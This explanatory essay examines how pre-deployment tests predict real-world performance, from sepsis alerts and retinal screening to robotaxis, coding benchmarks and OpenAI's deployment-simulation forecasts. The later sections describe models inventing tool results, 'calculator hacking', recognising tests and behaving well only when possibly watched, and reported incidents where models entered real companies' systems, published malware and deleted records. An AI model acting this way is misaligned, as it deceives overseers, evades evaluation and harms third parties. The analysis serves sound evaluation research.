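Epic released a new version in 2022, and by August 2025 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. It can be tuned on a hospital's own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters between August 2023 and March 2025. They used the scores that the model had produced in real time at four US health systems:

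| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Encounters with sepsis, among those analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

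These results broadly support Epic's claim about the new version. The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, so differences between patients can't explain the improvement.

The sites still differ a lot. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital, which are harder to predict. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with sicker patients and longer stays. This explanation is plausible, but with only four sites, several other differences between them would fit the results equally well.

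The last row of the table is needed to interpret the others. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

The results also depend on how alerts are counted. The shares in the fifth row count each patient once, and a flag is correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. If every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert, and sepsis has to begin within four hours, only 2% to 4% of alerts are correct. A nurse who gets every alert would see a share closer to that range.

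The alerts may also have affected which patients met the definition of sepsis. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have received neither, and the alert could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four sites already used alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

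### How prevalence changes the share of false alarms

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than at Oregon or Emory. The main reason is that sepsis was rarer there. The share of alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on three quantities:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

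Sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom the system raises an alarm, specificity is the share of healthy people for whom it does not, and prevalence is the share of people who are ill. Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and it screens 10,000 people in each of two places:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **10% prevalence:** ill | 900 | 100 |
| **10% prevalence:** healthy | 900 | 8,100 |
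| **1% prevalence:** ill | 90 | 10 |
| **1% prevalence:** healthy | 990 | 8,910 |

When prevalence falls from 10% to 1%, the share of alarms that are false rises from 50% to 92%, even though the system recognises ill and healthy people just as well as before. This is label shift, so a hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate the effect before it buys the system. At MetroHealth, about half of the flagged patients would have had sepsis if it had been as common there as in Oregon and the model's error rates had stayed the same.

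### Google's retinal screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. Google developed a system that grades this damage in photographs of the eye. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that before deployment the system was claimed to be more than 90% accurate, which the team called "human specialist level", and to give a result within ten minutes. Patients in Thailand could wait up to ten weeks for a result because the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes.

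Google's earlier test on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity (2019)*, analysed 25,326 "gradable" images, meaning those clear enough to assess. It could therefore show how well the system graded clear images, but not how often clinics would produce unclear ones.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's diabetic blindness system by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The visits continued for eight months, according to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). The MIT Technology Review article reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The system's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality, but the nurses often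 took photographs in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

At first, the clinics told patients whose images the system rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its diabetic patients each year. If the system rejected the images of a fifth of those screened, each of the 200 specialists would have about 2,700 extra patients a year. Beede and her colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records.

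The system's grading worked better in the clinics than its image requirements did. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For damage that threatens vision, its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. Read alone, this study would suggest that the system worked, and the interviews that it failed. Both sets of findings are credible because the study measured the grading, while the interviews covered what happened to patients and nurses when the system was used.

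A later study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), also found high accuracy but many ungradable images. It used a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites between 2019 and July 2023. For severe damage, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. The system classified 20.9% of images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for human graders, and its rate was 32.5% among patients over 60.

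The Indian data also show that, as expected, a larger share of alarms is correct when the condition is more common. Severe damage occurred in 3.7% of patients with gradable images, and 50.7% of the system's alarms for it were correct. A broader definition of dangerous damage covered 10.1% of patients, and 67.9% of alarms for it were correct, even though sensitivity and specificity were both slightly lower.

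Two kinds of selection probably inflate these accuracy figures. The researchers used only images on which all three human graders reached a consensus, and they calculated accuracy only on gradable images. A system that rejects difficult images has an easier set left to grade. Patients with rejected images were still referred, which reduces the risk of missed disease but leads to extra appointments that sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

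Retinal AI systems vary too widely in accuracy for Google's results to represent them all. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study of several systems, found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0%. At 14.3% specificity, a system raises a false alarm for six out of seven healthy people. In radiology, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed studies that tested models on both internal and external data. All six models did somewhat worse on external data, and the largest losses were often in specificity, but six models are too few to estimate a typical loss.

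### Driving records and the operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is a formal description of the conditions in which its developer designed it to drive itself, such as particular districts, road types, speeds and weather. A safety record applies only to the mix of conditions that the vehicles met within that domain.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why two public American sources are poor guides to which vehicles are safer. California has required companies to report disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control or a human test driver takes over. Companies choose their own routes and test strategies, so a company with a poor system can report few disengagements by testing on quiet roads. The federal government collects crash reports, but some are incomplete or describe the same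 crash twice, and crash counts are not adjusted for miles driven. At the same level of risk, a fleet that drives ten times as far will have about ten times as many crashes.

A fair comparison needs the miles driven and a suitable human benchmark. Waymo, which runs taxis without a human driver, has published several such comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The distance driven was about eight times that in the earlier Waymo study that Lin and colleagues discuss.

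The researchers restricted the human benchmark to the kinds of road that the taxis used, leaving out motorways. They also adjusted it for place, because the taxis drove more in busy districts than the average human driver does. If r is the human crash rate in a district and s is that district's share of Waymo's miles, the adjusted benchmark is

Σ s · r

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average rate is 3. If the taxis drive three quarters of their miles in the centre, weighting the human rates to match gives a fair benchmark of 5. This is importance weighting, applied to districts instead of patient records. A taxi fleet with a rate of 4 would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it.

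On this basis, Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries (95% interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Remaining flaws in the benchmark seem unlikely to account for all of these large differences. The interval for serious injuries is wide because such crashes are rare, and deaths are rarer still. American drivers have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below theirs. Lin and colleagues likewise estimate that comparing severe outcomes requires hundreds of millions of miles.

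Most of the study's researchers worked for Waymo. Lin and colleagues note that the operator has the best data on its own vehicles but also an interest in the result. Rather than dismissing such studies, they recommend transparent methods and independent replication where possible.

The 56.7 million miles come from only four cities, all with little snow, which limits what they can show about a fifth. The adjustment for place can predict how the human benchmark will change in a new city, but not Waymo's crash rate there. Good results in all four cities are a reason to expect good results in a new one with similar streets and weather. If the new city has icy winters, the record contains almost no relevant driving, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data. Waymo also chooses where to launch and when to suspend service, so the four cities aren't a random sample of American cities.

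### Coding benchmarks and real software work

Developers often test coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of each problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, solved about 62% of the problems. The benchmark does not measure how much faster programmers work when they have access to the model.

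METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

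The developers took 19% longer on the tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, so surveys in which programmers estimate their own time savings are weak evidence. Because METR assigned the tasks at random, differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the slowdown.

The benchmark tests what a model can do alone, while the trial tested how much models help developers who already know the code well and work on large, mature projects with high standards. A novice, or someone starting a new project, might have gained a lot from the same models.

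Another METR study, from August 2025, examined whether code that passes a project's tests is good enough to merge, that is, to add to the project's main code without changes. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. Its code passed the tests in 38% of cases, but none of the passing code was good enough to merge. Common faults included missing documentation, inadequate tests and poor code quality. METR estimated that each passing attempt would take 20 to 30 minutes to fix. Because only about seven attempts passed, the true share of passing code that is good enough to merge could still be as high as 35%.

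A larger follow-up in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, used problems from the benchmark itself. Maintainers of three projects reviewed code from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the code that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The models could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence of how to interpret benchmark scores than of the most these models could do.

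From August 2025, METR also tried to repeat its productivity trial with newer tools. In February 2026, it reported that returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, and the interval again included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those asked said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it.

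An invented example shows how withholding tasks distorts the result. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of 100 equally long tasks and doesn't affect the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If developers withhold 30 of the tasks on which it helps most, the trial contains 20 tasks with a benefit and 50 without, and the measured saving falls to 14%. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks may still be unrepresentative of the developers' work. The 19% slowdown is therefore a sound result for early 2025 models, but it is a poor forecast for 2026 models.

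### Which sites produce results

A similar selection bias affects which hospitals, cities and companies appear in field studies. Suppose a system works well at 60 of the 100 hospitals that adopt it. If half of those 60 publish their results, but only a tenth of the other 40 do, 30 of the 34 published studies will be favourable. A reader who assumes these studies are representative will think that the system works well at 88% of the hospitals. The bias can also go the other way if researchers are more interested in failures or journals are more willing to publish reports of them.

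Selection starts before publication, since hospitals that try a system and dislike it may never adopt it. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had staff who could evaluate the sepsis model and had tuned it on their own patients before using it. Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how the model performs without tuning, and they note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. Hospitals where nobody would notice a problem are therefore the least likely to appear in a study.

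Random sampling can remove some of this selection. Google's team drew about 400 images every quarter from all uses of its retinal system, so no clinic had to volunteer its results, but the published figures cover only the largest partner, Aravind Eye Hospitals. They are good evidence about Aravind's patients in Tamil Nadu but much weaker evidence about clinics that have less experience with eye disease or have not yet adopted the system.

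## Records of actual use and forecasts made from them

Field studies depend on which hospitals and companies agree to take part. A company that runs a chatbot can more easily take a random sample of its users' conversations, because it already has the records. Such a sample shows what the deployment population looked like in the recent past. OpenAI has also used such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

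### What people ask chatbots to do

By July 2025, about 700 million people a week were using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so that nobody had to read them. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection.

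An earlier estimate, based on online posts and articles, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think these sources were unrepresentative. People may well be more likely to write about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that reworded an email.

The mix also differs between products. Coding was the most common use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. OpenAI and Anthropic classify conversations differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a test set with ChatGPT's proportions would contain too little programming for Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that businesses that build Claude into their own software handed over tasks with little further input in 77% of their use, compared with about half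 of the use on its website.

Even for one product, the mix of uses changes over time. The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts the share of personal conversations with Claude at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. New features also change the mix. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

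### Whom the records leave out

Chatterji and colleagues sampled at random, but they excluded business, education and banned accounts, deleted conversations, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a set of regularly updated figures, also covers only accounts that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

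How much an exclusion matters depends on what the researchers want to estimate. Leaving out banned accounts, for example, hardly changes the share of messages about cooking, but it could greatly lower an estimate of how often people ask for help with crimes, since such requests are one reason for banning an account.

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on volunteers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with Chatterji and colleagues' paper, analysed 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The participants were online micro-workers who shared their histories for a fee, and two thirds of them were men. WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, came from people who let researchers collect their transcripts in exchange for free access to a chatbot. People who already paid for a chatbot had little reason to accept this offer.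 The extended version of WildChat runs from April 2023 to July 2025, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) drew 37,845 conversations from it.

### How deployment simulation works

Old conversations show what users ask, but the replies in them come from an old model. Deployment simulation replaces those replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which OpenAI published in June 2026:

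1. Researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions checks every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that it marks is the forecast.
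5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If a user once asked about a tax form, received an answer and then asked about a deduction, the new model sees the whole exchange and answers the second question. The user never receives that answer, so a harmful reply does no damage.

Sampling messages at random overrepresents long conversations, but it is the right design for estimating a rate per reply, which is how Williams and colleagues state their forecasts.

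The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as producing hateful content or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception and evasion, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

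### How well the forecasts did

The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing test, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they greatly exaggerate how common failures are. GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe reply to 16.3% of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but the grader found such replies in only 0.024% of its real traffic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, error rates on a similar set of prompts do not represent average traffic either. Developers can still hope that a rise in failures on the difficult prompts predicts a rise in real use.

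Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with difficult prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

This result is less decisive than it looks. Nine of the 13 cases come from two older releases, for which the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. The difficult prompts also produced no extremist replies from any model, so they could not predict a change in extremism and missed all three extremism cases. Without those cases, deployment simulation scores 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 of 10. The misses do show a real weakness in a test that every model passes, but extremism was so rare that deployment simulation's successful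 forecasts of it also rest on very little evidence. For GPT-5.1, the simulated rate rose from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, though not made entirely before release. The table shows some of them, as rates per 100,000 replies:

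| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Knowingly presenting false information as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
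| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched. This behavior was forecast to nearly disappear but became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is not among the 13 cases above because the difficult prompts covered only disallowed content.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused as forecasts.

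Williams and colleagues had planned a formal comparison with this simple alternative. If the forecast rate is p and the grader marks K of N real replies, the forecast's score is

−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Deployment simulation scored better than assuming that nothing would change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no overall gain. Its much better score on tool results and much worse score on false information almost exactly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

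OpenAI emphasises that deployment simulation did better where rates changed a lot. For eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was. But selecting cases where the rate changed puts the old rate at a disadvantage, because using it amounts to forecasting no change. Before release, developers also can't know which rates will change, only which changes the simulation predicts. Going by the published rates, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight cases. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in four of these and got the direction of change right in five.

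The comparison with difficult prompts is also weaker evidence than a single figure suggests. The researchers fitted the difficult-prompt results to past real rates and used the fit to forecast GPT-5.4's rates. Deployment simulation did better for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). They corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before release did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

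The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a short record. Calculator hacking was the only important new kind that the researchers knew of in these releases, and the audit would have found it in GPT-5.1 before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. If the audit catches any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, the researchers probably didn't miss a new one with a rate above about 1 in 35,000 replies, but only one past success supports that assumption. OpenAI says that the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

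### Changed conversations and unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed since the researchers sampled them, or because the replay differs from the conditions in which the released model works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

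forecast / observed = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / observed)

The first factor keeps the model and the replay the same, so only the conversations differ. The second uses conversations from the same release, so the difference is in how the model produced its replies.

Unfaithful replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and unfaithful replay must explain at least a factor of eight. For other kinds of misbehaviour, the two errors sometimes partly cancelled. A forecast can then be accurate by luck, so it is worth measuring the two errors separately.

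Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated replies in the replay and the software that served real users. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay but can't stop users' behavior from changing. However, the researchers report this split for only one release. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to its instructions for the models may explain some of the weekly variation. They now think sampling only the most recent conversations would probably have worked better.

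Replay is hardest when a model acts through tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the results of the commands. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

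To check how realistic the results were, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. But GPT-5.4 also powered the simulator, and a more capable model might notice differences that it missed.

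### Public conversations and excluded traffic

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues tested how well auditors could forecast misbehaviour rates without them. They replayed 100,000 conversations from a version of WildChat in which volunteers talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent OpenAI conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

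Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For deception and similar behaviour, the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the grader couldn't see that reasoning, though the difference was not statistically significant. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common. It might work less well for other companies' models, since it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models.

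The forecasts from OpenAI's own records also omit some kinds of use. Except in the Codex experiment, Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, Codex, use through other companies' software, employees' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded the same traffic when they checked the forecasts, so the check doesn't measure how the model behaves there. Suppose the excluded traffic makes up 30% of all replies and the model misbehaves three times as often there as in the rest. Even if the forecast is exactly right for the other 70%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the forecast.

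### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Conventional tests can also misrepresent deployment because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They also looked for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. "Metagaming" here means any reasoning by a model about how someone will oversee or judge its work.

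| Source of transcripts | Labelled as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model labelled the two remaining conventional tests as tests 98.9% and 99.5% of the time. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

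This matters for representativeness because looking like a test is a feature of the input, just as age is a feature of a patient. If the model's behaviour depends on it, a developer has to get its frequency right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations that it takes for tests and in 10% of the others. A test that it always recognises gives a rate of 1%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate is

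0.054 × 1% + 0.946 × 10% = 9.5%

A replay in which the model suspects a test 5.1% of the time also gives 9.5%. Adding conventional tests would not help, because the model believes almost none of their situations are real.

Models don't always behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often engage in metagaming heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because of what they thought the tests were for. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so, as with the second ImageNet test set, the tests predicted the models' ranking more reliably than their rates of heeding warnings.

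OpenAI concludes from the similar rates that models don't seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, but the chat experiment doesn't quite show this. It measured how often transcripts looked like tests, and two collections can look equally natural on average and still differ in ways that a model could learn to spot. Testing whether a classifier can tell replayed transcripts from real ones would be a direct check. The comparison of paired Codex sessions came closer to such a check.

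### Users who respond to the model

Replay assumes that users will send a new model roughly the messages they sent the old one. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such an assumption for open-ended conversation. What a user writes next depends on the model's last reply, the design of the product and the user's own plans. A record of past conversations doesn't show the process that will produce future ones, and specifying a probability distribution over all possible messages doesn't mean future messages will follow it.

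Deploying a model can change the population it has to deal with, which researchers call performative prediction. Replay measures how often the new model misbehaves on the old mix of messages, but the real rate depends on the mix it receives after deployment.

Suppose a new model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies about health and in 5 of every 100,000 other replies. If 10% of old messages are about health, developers who replay them will forecast a rate of 6.5 per 100,000. If the new model answers health questions so well that users ask more of them, and their share rises to 30%, the actual rate will be 9.5 per 100,000. Importance weighting could correct the forecast if developers knew the new share, but they learn it only after release.

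The same thing happens within a conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in the replay, but after release the new model will have written them, and users will have responded to what it said. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply at a time, because longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

The measured errors partly answer this objection. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the change in conversations altered no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. A forecast can still be useful if the population shifts gradually from one release to the next, and comparing each forecast with later records shows whether it was. Mukundan and colleagues also accept that a distribution may be defensible for a narrow workflow, such as answering questions about one company's products.

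But the reply covers only changes like those already observed. All the models in the study belong to one series, released within about seven months, and each release is closer to one observation than to hundreds of thousands. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model can suddenly book travel or run a business's accounts, old conversations may contain hardly any examples of the requests that matter most.

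### Safe tests and dangerous options

Test designers have to keep even the most realistic test safe, so they can't give an untrusted model real control of a power station. But a useful deployment often has to give the model some power to cause harm, for instance by letting it send money or delete files. A capable model that was hiding its intentions could look for this difference. It could behave well whenever a situation might be a test and misbehave only when it could rule that out, so it would not have to recognise every test.

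A result near 50% on paired transcripts is an average, so it can't rule this out. A detector that was always right about one session in 1,000 and right half the time about the rest would score 50.05% overall. If those rare sessions gave the model an opportunity that no safe test could contain, the tests would provide no direct evidence about 100 of every 100,000 sessions. Most of the misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues measured was rarer than that, though they counted replies rather than sessions.

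This is again a problem of missing support. Developers can only count how often a model suspects a test in situations that are safe to create, so measuring evaluation awareness more carefully won't show how the model would respond to a truly dangerous option. They would have to give the model such an option to find out.

The objection is much weaker for ordinary chat. When the harm lies in the text of a reply, such as hateful content, the model can write the same text in a replay as in real use, and the researchers can withhold it from the user. For agents with real powers, the strongest answer to the objection is that current models may not be capable of such a strategy, which requires a hidden aim, a reliable way to identify real opportunities and enough consistency to avoid a slip during testing. Developers can also extend a model's powers in small steps and study its behaviour at each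 step before allowing the next. This limits the harm from a wrong forecast, but every step still gives the model an option that the earlier tests did not include.

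## Reports of AI agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In 2026, Anthropic reported that four of its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be closed. Two of the four described the real internet as a simulation while doing so.

### The seven runs

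Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three incidents across six runs, all in tests from one outside partner, Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and added a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

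| Model | Runs | How it came to leave the exercise | What it said about its real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its assigned target unreachable by accident | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Could not find the hidden information | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Chose a plan that led outside the exercise | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its assigned target shut down after 24 hours | Simulated, until near the end |

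Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Opus 4.7 copied a company's user records and deleted some of them. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for ending it didn't work.

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real, but was wrong about having permission to access its systems. When researchers interrupted replays of its run and asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there, but when asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had. Editing the transcript to include a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the company's systems (67% of replays, compared with 69% before). Including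 a notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing each output the model had received during its run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Its reasoning described the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in 27%. Even among the actions where it took a position, it called the outputs real only about 1.5% of the time.

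Mythos 5 could therefore recognise signs of the real internet. The comparison can't show what stopped it from doing so during the run, because the copies lacked both the false instruction and the model's earlier conclusions and actions.

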